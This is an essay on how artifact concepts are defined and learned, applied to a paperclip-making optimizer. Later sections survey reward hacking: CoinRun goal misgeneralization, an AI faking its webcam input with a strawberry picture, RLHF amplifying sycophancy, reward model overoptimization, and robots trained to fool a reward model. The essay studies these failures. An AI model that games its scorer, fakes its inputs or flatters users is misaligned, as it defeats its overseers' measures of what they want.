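The inventor of a new kind of artifact can hardly be wrong about what that kind is. Koslicki reports that Thomasson compares the inventor to a parent naming a child, who isn't trying to discover the child's name. The inventor can still fail to produce the thing, or be deceived about having made anything. Thomasson discusses a story in which aliens have secretly produced all our pencils as monitoring devices. On her view, people would then be wrong to think they had made pencils, but the aliens would not be wrong about what they had made.

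On Thomasson's theory, an optimizer that is the first maker of squiggles can't be wrong about what a squiggle is. It can be wrong about paperclips, because they had earlier makers and its concept must largely match that of some group of them. An optimizer that called heaps of dirt paperclips would fail this outside check, which a purely private concept would lack.

Verdejo (2014) argues in *Against Artifactual Epistemic Privilege* that makers lose their special authority if anti-individualism is true. Anti-individualism is the view that what a person's concepts are about depends partly on their surroundings and community. On that view, an optimizer that learned the word "paperclip" from human speakers might apply its own rule perfectly and still be wrong about what counts as a paperclip.

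Juvshik thinks that the group can sometimes overrule the maker. A child who regards her lumpy pancakes as a failure may have made pancakes after all if her family accepts them as pancakes. To correct the optimizer, people would have to do the opposite and reject something that the maker accepts. Juvshik holds that some artifacts depend on both the maker's intention and the group's acceptance, which would give the group a veto. But he allows that in some contexts an artifact depends on the maker alone, and a factory with no people near it seems to be such a context.

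These checks can show that the optimizer's products are not paperclips, but this has no effect on what it produces unless its own rule refers to the outside standard. An agent that sorts by outline will go on making B whatever the correct theory of artifacts is. Suppose someone builds Thomasson's condition into the goal, so that the agent wants objects whose maker's concept largely matches that of some group of earlier makers. The word "some" is a weakness because, after the first production run, the optimizer and any copies of it are also earlier makers, and each new concept can match theirs instead of ours.

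### Gradual drift between generations

Suppose that a kind's first makers share a concept with 20 equally important features, and each later generation of makers replaces one of the original features with a new one. Half of the original features remain after ten generations and none after twenty, even though each generation's concept shares 19 of its 20 features with the previous generation's.

Fewer original features are lost if each generation replaces a feature at random. The expected share remaining after n generations is then 0.95ⁿ, so about seven of the twenty remain after 20 generations and about two after 45. An optimizer is probably closer to the first case. Once it has replaced an expensive feature with a cheap one, changing that feature again would save little, so its next saving will come from a different one. It would keep only the features that its score depends on or that cost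 nothing.

Thomasson knows that her condition permits drift. Adding machines developed continuously into computers, and the men's knickerbockers of the 1850s gave rise to both sporting breeches and women's underwear. Her condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it leaves open whether the first and last members of such a series belong to one kind. She calls the exact line between kinds "a relatively boring issue". That is reasonable when the line affects, at most, how a tailor classifies jackets, but the maximizer's entire utility depends on it. The ban on sudden ruptures doesn't help much either. The condition compares one concept with another, regardless of how much time separates them, so an optimizer could go through twenty generations in an afternoon without a rupture.

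Even in a single generation, a product can differ from earlier ones more than the word "largely" suggests, because Thomasson uses it twice. If it means 80 per cent both times, a maker's concept may keep 16 of the 20 earlier features and add four new ones, and the product may realize only 16 of the concept's 20. If the four missing features are all inherited, the product has just 12 of the original 20. Thomasson mentions such cases and says only that it would be doubtful whether the object was a K. The percentages also depend on how one counts features. Listing the double loop as three separate bends makes B a better match, and listing several ways of handling a clip makes it a worse one.

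One repair is to compare every maker's concept with the first makers' concept instead of the latest group's. At a threshold of 80 per cent, drift then stops after four replacements, however many generations there are. This is close to treating paperclips as a strict kind, like Peking duck. But it would also rule out legitimate innovation. A plastic hotel card has little in common with the first metal keys, and Thomasson loosened her condition to accommodate such cases.

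The first maker's intention can also be a poor guide to what an artifact is. Koslicki asks us to suppose that Alexander Graham Bell meant the telephone as an aid for people with impaired hearing. If his intention settled the matter, every later telephone would be a hearing aid. Evnine replies that users can create a new kind by deliberately establishing a new practice, so "telephone" has named two kinds in turn. This would let the first maker's intention define the original kind without ruling out innovation. It would also sensibly classify the optimizer's drifted products as a new kind of thing and not as paperclips. But it would mean that the hotel card is not a key in the old sense, which few people would accept.

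Anchoring only the central features would be less strict. Juvshik, following Thomasson, observes that a sloping roof that starts near the ground is more central to being an A-frame cottage than wooden walls are. If the central features of a paperclip are that it grips loose sheets and comes off without damaging them, then plastic clips count as paperclips and B does not, however many generations of makers led to it. But this restores a functional definition of paperclips, which again has trouble with broken clips and clips made only for display.

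Another option, which none of these philosophers considers, is to leave Thomasson's condition loose but not count the optimizer's own output as precedent. Human makers could still change the concept, but the optimizer would have to match some group of human makers every time and could not build on its own departures. It could copy any human innovation but add only a little of its own, even where its ideas were good. If people began to copy the optimizer's designs, however, its departures would still become part of the human concept.

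## How people sort artifacts and what a learner takes from their labels

Thomasson, Elder and the other philosophers checked their theories mainly against their own sense of what counts as a chair, a boat or a stop sign. An agent that learns about paperclips from human labels depends on how ordinary people sort things. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the 1980s, and their participants do not consistently follow one rule.

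### Function against form

Many psychologists at that time thought that a concept has two parts, a set of typical features that people use to identify things quickly and a core that they fall back on when those features leave them in doubt. For tigers or gold, the core would be a hidden trait such as a genetic code or an atomic weight. For artifacts, the main candidate was function. Lance Rips had found that people tend to call an object a lampshade if they hear that its manufacturer meant it as one, even if it looks like an umbrella.

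Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, tested whether an artifact's function determines which kind it belongs to. From 28 everyday artifact names, they kept 17 that had an obvious neighbour, as "boots" has "shoes". Twenty people described what they took each kind's function to be, in enough detail to distinguish it from its neighbours. A new group of 24 then tried to name each kind from its function alone, and for every kind at least half of them succeeded. Malt and Johnson checked descriptions of typical appearance in a similar way and dropped the five kinds that failed, leaving twelve.

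In the first experiment, 40 people read about objects that had the standard function and either a usual or an unusual appearance. The unusual sweater is made of rubber, with buckles across the back and sleeves that end in gloves, but people still wear it over a shirt for warmth. Participants rated each object from 1 (definitely not a sweater, for example) to 7 (definitely a sweater), with 4 meaning "can't decide".

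The second experiment, with 56 participants, kept the usual appearance and varied the function. The boat always had a wedge shape, a sail, an anchor and wooden sides. In the normal version, it carried people for work or recreation. In the version Malt and Johnson called "related", it held dangerous criminals offshore. In the "bizarre" version, it sheltered and transported marine animals on their way back to the wild. In the "denial" version, so called because the description explicitly rules out the standard function, it collected sterile samples with nobody allowed on board.

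| Appearance | Function | Mean rating | Kinds rated above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| unusual | standard | 4.35 | 7 of 12 |
| usual | related | 5.17 | 11 of 12 |
| usual | bizarre | 4.67 | 9 of 12 |
| usual | denial | 4.14 | 7 of 12 |

Objects with both the usual appearance and the standard function averaged 6.58 in the first experiment and 6.54 in the second. Five of the twelve objects with only the standard function fell below the midpoint, so function was not sufficient for those five. Malt and Johnson also conclude that function is not strictly necessary, since seven of the twelve kinds stayed above the midpoint even when the description ruled out the standard function.

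The evidence on necessity is weaker than the count suggests. An average of 4.14 is very close to "can't decide", and it could arise because everyone was unsure or because half the participants said yes and half said no. It is safer to conclude that people give weight to both form and function. Changing the appearance lowered the average by 2.23 points, and ruling out the function lowered it by 2.40. These figures are not strictly comparable, because there is no common scale for how odd a rubber sweater and a boat without people are.

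Malt and Johnson answer the objection that they defined the functions too narrowly by arguing that a broader function would not pick out boats. If boats are for keeping any sort of thing above water, the sampling vessel has the function of a boat, but so do rafts and life preservers. Chairs and stools posed the same difficulty for function essentialism.

They also cite signs that people do not expect artifact kinds to have sharp boundaries. People regard a penguin as odd but fully a bird, whereas they regard a lamp as only "sort of" a piece of furniture. In earlier work, Malt found that people are more willing to say "you can call it whichever you want" about a hard-to-classify object if it is an artifact than if it is a natural kind. This attitude is sensible for many purposes, but people who are asked for yes-or-no labels will give them even when they think the question has no answer.

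### Original design and current use

Malt and Johnson (1992) described a rubber sphere made and sold to carry people over water. It had a suction cup to hold it in place, and a team of dolphins pulled it. Participants did not accept it as a boat. In *The Essence of Artifacts*, Kelemen and Carey (2007) defend the importance of function against this result. They argue that adults take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the design stance, assuming that a designer made the object to do something and that this intended function explains its form, its possible uses and its kind.

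On this account, people look for the best explanation of everything they know about an object rather than applying a definition, and they infer function from form as readily as form from function. Kelemen and Carey suggest that the participants did not believe anyone would design a dolphin-drawn sphere to carry passengers when better boats were available. That is plausible, but the same reply could be given whenever people reject an object that has the stated function. A fairer test would include a believable reason for the design, such as a marine park that bans engines and sails, and would check whether more people then accept the sphere as a boat.

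Disbelief explains the 1989 sampling vessel less well. Its purpose was credible and was not that of a boat, yet its form may have led many participants to call it one. Paul Bloom's 1996 proposal, from which Thomasson started, explains this more easily because it treats an object's looks and likely uses as evidence of the kind its maker had in mind. Someone who wanted to collect samples without a crew could well have set out to build a boat for the job. The dolphin-drawn sphere does not give the impression that its maker set out to build a boat.

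Other experiments asked about objects that were made for one purpose but are now used for another. Matan and Carey (2001), in *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, described an object that one person had made for brewing tea and another was using to water flowers. Adults generally judged it a teapot, which confirmed an unpublished result by Hall. Adults in a study by Kelemen also judged that a device for exercising backs was still for that purpose, although its owners used it every day to stretch clothes. Richards and colleagues found that adults do not accept a shower cap made of paper, presumably because the material suggests that its maker intended it for another use.

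Even adults do not uniformly prefer original design. When German and Johnson asked adults what unfamiliar objects were "really for", most at first chose the designer's purpose on half of the trials or fewer. Kelemen and Carey suspect a problem with the items. If they are right, judgments about an object's purpose depend on how an experimenter describes it, and the same is likely true of people who label objects for a machine.

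None of these experiments used the four test items, but they suggest some predictions. If adults weight original design most heavily, a paperclip that someone has straightened to reset a telephone is still a paperclip. B is harder because its maker may have intended a paperclip, but people who see a wire too small to grip anything may refuse to believe it, as they perhaps did with the dolphins. D has no maker. Gelman and Bloom found that children from the age of three tend to call a familiar shape a "hat" or a "belt" if told that someone made it on purpose, and to name only the material if told that it came about by accident. By analogy, people who know D's history might call it a piece of wire, while people who find it in a drawer would probably call it a paperclip. The label then depends on information that is in neither the object nor a photograph of it.

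### How children change the rule

Children are the most thoroughly studied learners of artifact kinds, and they start from much the same evidence as a machine would, namely labeled examples. For a long time, experiments indicated that until the age of six or seven, children extend an artifact's name to things of similar shape, even when their functions differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is also evidence that young children distinguish artifacts from other things more by perceptual features, such as shape and patterns of movement, than by function or intention.

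Later studies found that even young children sometimes sort artifacts by function. Kelemen and Carey point out that many early experiments used functions that had little to do with an object's shape, such as rattling, absorbing water or being soft enough to take a pin. Children had no reason to think that anyone had designed the objects to do these things. Deborah Kemler Nelson and colleagues instead gave two-year-olds a "gidget", a rectangular toy with a hinged flap that slots into its base like a puzzle piece. After exploring it briefly, the children had to find another gidget. They chose an object with a differently shaped base and flap that worked the same way over one that looked more like the original but had a flap that slid in like a drawer.

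So children can sort by function very early if they can see how the function depends on the structure. The idea that original design takes precedence over current use seems to come later. In Matan and Carey's experiments, six-year-olds judged the teapot much as adults did and mentioned its origin in their explanations. Four-year-olds almost never mentioned its origin, and the order in which the story presented the two functions affected their choice. In a similar story, one character made an object to eat dinner on, and another threw it around in a park before anyone had eaten from it. Many of the four-year-olds had trouble remembering who had made it and why, as if this had no bearing on whether it was a plate or a frisbee.

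Researchers disagree about the age at which this changes. Kelemen told four- and five-year-olds about an object that one person designed to squeeze lemons and another then used to pick up snails. Like adults, the children tended to say that it was for squeezing lemons. In a follow-up with real objects, five-year-olds chose the designed function 72 per cent of the time on average, while three-year-olds were at chance. In *Was It Designed To Do That?*, Asher and Kemler Nelson (2008) encouraged three- and four-year-olds to ask adults about unfamiliar artifacts. Some of the children then saw a function that explained the object's structure, and others saw one that the object could perform but that did not explain its structure. The second group asked more follow-up questions. Asher and Kemler Nelson infer that preschoolers take design into account, but the children may have noticed only that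 the structure and the function fitted badly, without thinking about a designer.

Part of the disagreement comes from the questions children are asked. German and Johnson told five-year-olds about an object that one person made and named, and that another person later used for something else and called by a different name. The children favoured the maker's name for the object, but did not reliably favour the maker's purpose when asked what it was really for. A child can therefore think the maker has the right to name an object without thinking the maker's purpose determines what it is for. Kelemen and Carey conclude from the evidence as a whole that children develop a full grasp of design between about four and six, and show signs of it earlier under favourable conditions.

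Kelemen and Carey describe this development as a real but modest change in the concept. A two-year-old might count a flower vase that someone drinks from as a "glass", while an older child would count it as a vase. Both children can correctly name every ordinary glass in the kitchen, because nearly everything people drink from there was made for drinking. Only an unusual case reveals the difference. Kelemen and Carey suggest that an adult's correction in such a case ("that's a vase") may help change the child's rule, but a machine that learns from kitchen photographs may never get that correction.

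### Good examples that are not average

People also judge some members of a kind to be better examples than others, and a learner may get ratings of this instead of yes-or-no labels. A robin, for instance, is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. One explanation is that the best example most resembles the other members, so it lies near the category's average.

Lawrence Barsalou showed in 1985 that this doesn't hold generally. He compared people's ratings of how good an example each item was with its resemblance to the rest of the category and its closeness to an ideal, the property that would best serve the category's purpose. For categories built around a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet, the best examples were near the ideal. Resemblance mattered mainly for ordinary categories such as vegetables, but an ideal affected ratings there too, since people rated nutritious vegetables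 as better examples. Later work has confirmed the main conclusions.

This has a consequence for optimizers, though Barsalou did not draw it. Suppose people rate three diet foods with 400, 250 and 100 calories as fair, good and very good examples. A learner that expects the best example to be average will fit these ratings poorly, because the average is 250 calories and the best-rated food has 100. A learner that fits the trend will conclude that fewer calories are always better, and that the best diet food has none. Gravel also has no calories, and the ratings don't rule it out because participants were only asked about foods. The learner needs some other source for the requirement that a diet food be food.

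People might rate paperclips by their resemblance to other clips or by how close they come to an ideal, such as holding paper with as little metal as possible. If they rate by resemblance, the highest-rated object is an ordinary clip, and a search for high ratings would lead back to A. If they rate by the ideal, the highest-rated object may be one that nobody has seen yet. It might be an excellent invention, or a wire so thin that it scores perfectly on economy but breaks at the first use.

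### What happens when labellers disagree

These results count against treating human labels as the output of one rule that a learner could recover with enough data. People's answers depend on an object's form, function and history, on how it is described, and on whether they are asked what it is called or what it is for. The psychologists disagree about how to explain this. Kelemen and Carey would say that inference about design, a single kind of reasoning, explains most of it. But that reasoning draws on everything a person knows, so it doesn't give a learner a fixed test to apply to the object alone.

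Combining many people's labels can hide their disagreement. Suppose that, of the three paperclip rules from the beginning of this discussion, 40 per cent of labellers go by shape, 25 per cent by whether the object can hold paper, and 35 per cent by whether someone made it to hold paper. Only the 40 per cent who go by shape accept B, while 60 per cent accept C and 65 per cent accept D. A learner that follows the majority will accept A, C and D, as the smallest group does. The other three-quarters of labellers would label at least one object differently.

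Keeping the ratings as degrees avoids this, but leaves open how much a doubtful object should count. Suppose that people rated B as they rated the denial items of Malt and Johnson, at 4.14, and rated ordinary clips at 6.54. If an agent counts everything above the midpoint as a paperclip, B is worth as much as A. If it instead rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and gives proportional credit, B is worth about 0.52 and A about 0.92. An agent with a fixed supply of steel would then prefer B if B took less than 57 per cent of the steel that A takes, as a microscopic wire easily would. Participants who gave a rating of about 4 meant that they couldn't decide, but the agent treats that rating as a little over half a paperclip.

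### Many rules fit the same examples

Even if labellers agreed perfectly, their labels could fit many different rules. The three yes-or-no features in the table of test items (clip shape, ability to hold paper, made on purpose) allow 8 combinations. A rule accepts or rejects each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose the labelled examples come from an office and include only ordinary clips, which have all three features, and things such as pencils, which are made on purpose but aren't clip-shaped and can't hold paper. These examples settle only two of the combinations, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit them equally well, no matter how many clips and pencils are labelled.

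Labels for B, C and D would reduce the number to 8. One well-chosen unusual object is therefore more informative than any number of ordinary ones. But the calculation assumes the learner considers only these three features. If it also considers whether an object is on a desk, and all the paperclips and pencils are on desks, the number of rules that fit rises from 64 to 16,384, and some of those rules accept only paperclips on desks.

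A learner's tendencies make some of these rules easier to acquire than others, and they determine which rule it learns when the examples fit several. A cautious designer might have it adopt the narrowest rule that fits, but it would then reject good clips in a new colour. Most systems have no such instruction, and two older cases show what they can learn instead.

In 2015, the Google engineers Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka published pictures they had made using an image classifier. They started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to raise the classifier's score for a chosen category, while keeping neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in real photographs. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with parts of a muscular arm attached. The engineers suggested that perhaps none of the classifier's training images had shown a dumbbell without a weightlifter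 holding it.

The pictures show that an arm raised the score, but not that the network needed one. It might have recognized a dumbbell on an empty floor without difficulty. Treating an arm as evidence of a dumbbell is good enough for sorting photographs, since the two often appear together. It becomes a fault when a procedure searches for the highest score, as the engineers' did, because the search then produces the arm along with the dumbbell.

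The other example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right of the level. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in experiments published in 2022, trained agents on that version and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

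These agents were correctly rewarded for reaching the coin every time, but in training the coin was at the end of the level, so heading for either one earned the same reward. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the failure became less frequent, as one would expect from the calculation about unusual objects. There is the same uncertainty about what the agents learned. "Reach the end of the level" and "keep moving right" both fit their behaviour, and an experimenter would need levels in which the two goals require different actions to tell which is correct.

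### The strawberry and the picture of the strawberry

A learner that sees through a camera may also confuse a thing with its image. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* returns to the strawberry lesson, in which a teacher classifies objects shown to a webcam. The AI receives only a pattern of pixels. The teacher wants to convey that the pattern was caused by a strawberry, but the AI could instead learn that "strawberry" means the pattern itself. It could then reach its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of its own webcam.

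More ordinary examples do not remove this ambiguity. Suppose the AI has learned the right concept and classifies objects by inferring from the pixels what is probably in front of the camera. A rule that accepts any pixel pattern from which one would infer a strawberry would give the same answers. On webcam images alone, the concept and the pixel rule never disagree, however many plastic fakes the teacher includes. They disagree only when the AI knows something that the current image doesn't show, such as that it has just put up the picture itself.

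A teacher could try letting the AI watch her place a photograph of a strawberry in front of the camera, then labeling the result "not a strawberry". If the final image is the same as that of a real strawberry, no rule about the final image can fit both labels. A rule about the whole sequence of images still can, by rejecting any strawberry pattern that appears after a hand holding a card. That rule is more complicated than "there must be a strawberry there", and a learner that prefers simple rules may discard it, depending on which concepts its world model makes simple. Arbital does not discuss this lesson, but it treats the general difficulty as an open problem and notes that almost nothing people want from an advanced agent is for it to see certain pixels.

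Arbital also proposes a small version of the problem for researchers to try to solve. They would build a system that has a causal model of its surroundings and can learn concepts at any level of that model, including its own sense data. The system would have to pursue a learned goal and be able to fake its own input. It succeeds if it pursues the real object even when it could fake the input.

The last condition is essential because an agent that cannot hold up a picture will fetch real strawberries under either concept. An agent whose goal concerns only pixels will also fetch the strawberry if that takes three steps and printing a picture takes ten. The experimenter therefore has to make faking the quicker option and make sure the agent knows about it.

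### Learning from words as well as examples

The CoinRun agents and the dumbbell classifier learned only from examples and a score. A vision-language model learns from text as well as images. It may have read that paperclips hold paper and that a dumbbell is a weight, which would be evidence against rules that fit all the photographs. It may also have read text in which people call the same object by different names. It can learn from text which rules people state, but Malt and Johnson's participants did not consistently sort boats and sweaters by the functions they had stated for them.

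Their materials could be used to test what such a model has learned. An experimenter could show it the rubber sweater and the crewless boat, with the function written underneath, and compare its ratings with people's. The human average would describe how people answer, but it would not be an answer key, since some of these objects may have no correct answer. Asking the model to fetch or design a boat would also be useful, because that is a more demanding use of the concept than saying whether something is a boat.

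## What hard search does to a fixed concept

An agent that has to fetch or design a boat must search for one, and the effect of search is easiest to see when the concept stays fixed. Suppose a frozen scorer gives every possible output x a score r(x), and a separate system, the policy, learns to produce outputs with high scores. If those outputs stop matching what people wanted, the cause can't be a change in the scorer's rule.

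### Reweighting the base distribution

With no other constraint, a policy would produce only the highest-scoring output it could find. Developers who fine-tune language models this way usually add a penalty for moving away from the base distribution. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/p0(x)),

where p0(x) is the probability of x in the base distribution and p(x) is its probability under the new policy. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat. A policy that always produced something the base distribution contained once in a hundred outputs would be ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, away from it.

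If the policy maximizes its average score minus β times this divergence, the best distribution is

p*(x) ∝ p0(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

Here p*(x) is the probability of x after optimization, and β is the penalty per nat, so a low β means strong optimization pressure. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each result by the total gives the probabilities. An output that never occurs in the base distribution keeps a probability of zero, so this kind of optimization changes only how often the base distribution's outputs occur.

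In a paperclip factory with invented numbers, real clips score 0.90 and make up 20 per cent of the base distribution. Useless look-alikes, such as the microscopic wires of item B, score 0.95 and make up 1 per cent. The other 79 per cent are obvious failures that score 0.10. At β = 0.2, the three weights are 0.20 · e^4.5 ≈ 18.0, 0.01 · e^4.75 ≈ 1.2 and 0.79 · e^0.5 ≈ 1.3. They add up to about 20.5, so real clips now make up 18.0/20.5, or 88 per cent.

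| Pressure | Real clips | Look-alikes | Failures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 1% | 79% | 0.27 |
| β = 0.2 | 88% | 6% | 6% | 0.85 |
| β = 0.02 | 62% | 38% | 0% | 0.92 |
| β = 0.01 | 12% | 88% | 0% | 0.94 |

The share of real clips rises to about 93 per cent near β = 0.12 and then falls. The average score rises throughout, so a manager who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

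Real clips first gain share and then lose it because a class of outputs grows only while its average score is above the current average for everything the policy makes. That overall average starts at 0.27, far below the averages for real clips (0.90) and look-alikes (0.95). Once the failures have almost gone, it passes 0.90 and real clips start to lose share. From then on, the outcome depends on the 0.05 difference between the two scores, which multiplies the odds of a look-alike against a real clip by only 1.3 at β = 0.2, but by 148 at β = 0.01.

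If the scorer counts anything with a score above 0.5 as a paperclip, 20 of every 21 objects it accepts in the base distribution are real clips. At β = 0.01, only about one in eight accepted objects is a real clip.

Best-of-n selection applies optimization pressure without any training. It draws n outputs from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n means a harder search. If no two outputs tie, the distribution of the kept output lies ln n − (n − 1)/n nats from the base distribution, which is about 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. In the factory, selection keeps a look-alike whenever the batch contains one. It keeps a real clip if the batch contains a real clip and no look-alike, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.79ⁿ. This probability peaks at 83 per cent for n = 14, then falls to 37 per cent for n = 100 and below 1 per cent for n = 500.

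In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) treat both methods as reweighting the base distribution towards high scores. They use this to explain why training on human feedback can make language models more likely to agree with users who are mistaken. Under weak pressure, the share p of outputs with some trait changes by roughly p(1 − p)/β times the difference in average score between outputs with the trait and outputs without it. A rare trait therefore grows slowly at first, even if it scores very well. At β = 1, real clips in the factory have gained 15 percentage points and look-alikes less than one, so a short trial run could easily miss the look-alikes.

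### Extremal Goodhart and the tail of the error

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) separates several mechanisms behind it, two of which matter here. Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. The tallest candidates are better than average but not as good as their height suggests. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches cases outside the range in which the correlation held, where the proxy may relate to the goal quite differently.

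The factory is an example of extremal Goodhart. Across the base distribution, the correlation between an object's score and its being a real clip is about 0.97. Among objects that score above 0.5, the correlation is −1, because the look-alikes score higher than the real clips. A strong search selects almost entirely from these high-scoring objects.

The damage at the extremes depends on how common large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the scorer's error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. For heavy-tailed errors, they prove that some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence from the base policy, yet are no more useful than it.

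Suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that raises this share to one in a thousand adds at least one point to its average score, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 0.013 nats. It can get the same gain with a divergence of less than 0.00003 nats by making errors above a million occur once in a million outputs. Nearly all of its outputs are the same as before, so their average true value hardly changes. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, making errors above 1,000 occur once in a thousand outputs requires a divergence of about 500 nats. A KL penalty therefore does almost nothing to stop a policy from exploiting heavy-tailed errors, though it is a serious obstacle to exploiting light-tailed ones.

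Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the average true value without limit. They find much the same division when they model search as accepting any output that scores above a threshold. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) likewise prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether excessive optimization is merely useless (the weak law) or harmful (the strong law).

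The reassuring result depends heavily on the scorer's errors being independent of true value. An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how easily the result fails otherwise. Suppose true value, V, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer errs only when V is between −1 and 1, where its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of V. Yet an extremely high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large error than from an excellent output, so the hardest search almost never finds outputs with V above 1. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to formalize Goodhart's law without assuming independence.

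Scores in the factory also run from 0 to 1, which rules out a heavy tail, yet the real clips disappear because the largest overestimates all fall on useless objects. For a learned concept, this pattern of errors is probably a more realistic danger than a heavy tail. If a scorer relies on outline, its errors will be concentrated on objects that have a clip's outline but not its grip.

Measurements on real scorers support this. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for unusually high-scoring strings found only very improbable ones. A policy that used the best of them 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original policy and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. Yet other researchers had already observed true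 performance fall as optimization continued. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments probably depended on true value, though they allow that those reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

### How far a scorer can be trusted

The experiments they had in mind are those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its "gold" score counted as the truth. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices, optimized language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. It first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

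best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

R is the change in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times what it was at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

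They attribute the decline, which b governs, mainly to extremal Goodhart. Their example is a proxy that learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keeps rewarding length well after it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more search. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base policy than best-of-n did for a similar effect, so KL divergence is a reliable measure of optimization pressure only within a single method.

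Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model.

More recent work asks how much search a given amount of human feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward that is roughly proportional to

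√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of pairwise comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Once K exceeds about ln M, further search can't help, because the comparisons contain too little information to guide it. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for people, they trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n selection up to n = 8,192. The peak gain followed √(ln M) closely, although ln M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

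On either formula, extra labels increase the gain slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only about 40 per cent. The theory may also be too optimistic about concepts. Aouad and colleagues assume that the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, so a response that nobody compared is on average as good as any other. This explains why gains level off, but it leaves out the possibility that the scorer systematically overrates a class of objects. In the factory, such a class makes the real clips disappear.

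### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Gao and colleagues could recognize excessive optimization because the gold score fell. That warning sign was missing in *CriticHack*, where Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms against Robometer, a published reward model. Robometer takes eight video frames and a written instruction and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. It stayed frozen throughout.

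In the main task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. Luo and colleagues counted a wrong-object failure if the robot failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further. They determined these outcomes from the simulator's record of drawer positions, which Robometer did not receive. For comparison, they trained other policies in the same way on the simulator's measure of task completion.

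They then ran the trained policies on a physical arm in front of a matching cabinet, without further training. They ran 120 trials of the initial policy and 120 for each reward, divided equally among three separately trained policies.

| Policy | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, robot | Wrong drawer, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
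| trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| trained on true completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training on the reward model Robometer raised success by 10.2 points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Both rose in all five training runs. Training on true completion raised success at least as much but left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged, so the increase in those failures came from the reward, not the training method. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced the same pattern.

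On the physical robot, the wrong-object rate was 14.2 points higher after Robometer training than after completion training, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 25 points. The success rate was also 6.7 points higher, but this rise is less certain because its interval includes zero. The robot trials therefore confirm that the error grew, but are weaker evidence that success and error grew together.

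Two common checks would have missed the problem. One is whether task success improves, and it did. The other is whether the reward model distinguishes successes from failures. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85 per cent of the time. That figure is high mainly because the robot achieved little of anything in 352 of the 424 failures, and those are easy to recognize. When the comparison is limited to wrong-object failures, the figure falls to 54 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

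Luo and colleagues also rescored the same videos with different instructions. Every score fell almost to zero when the instruction was to pick up a cup. But when it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 average for attempts that had opened the top one. Robometer's score evidently depends on whether the robot opened a drawer, but hardly on which drawer it opened.

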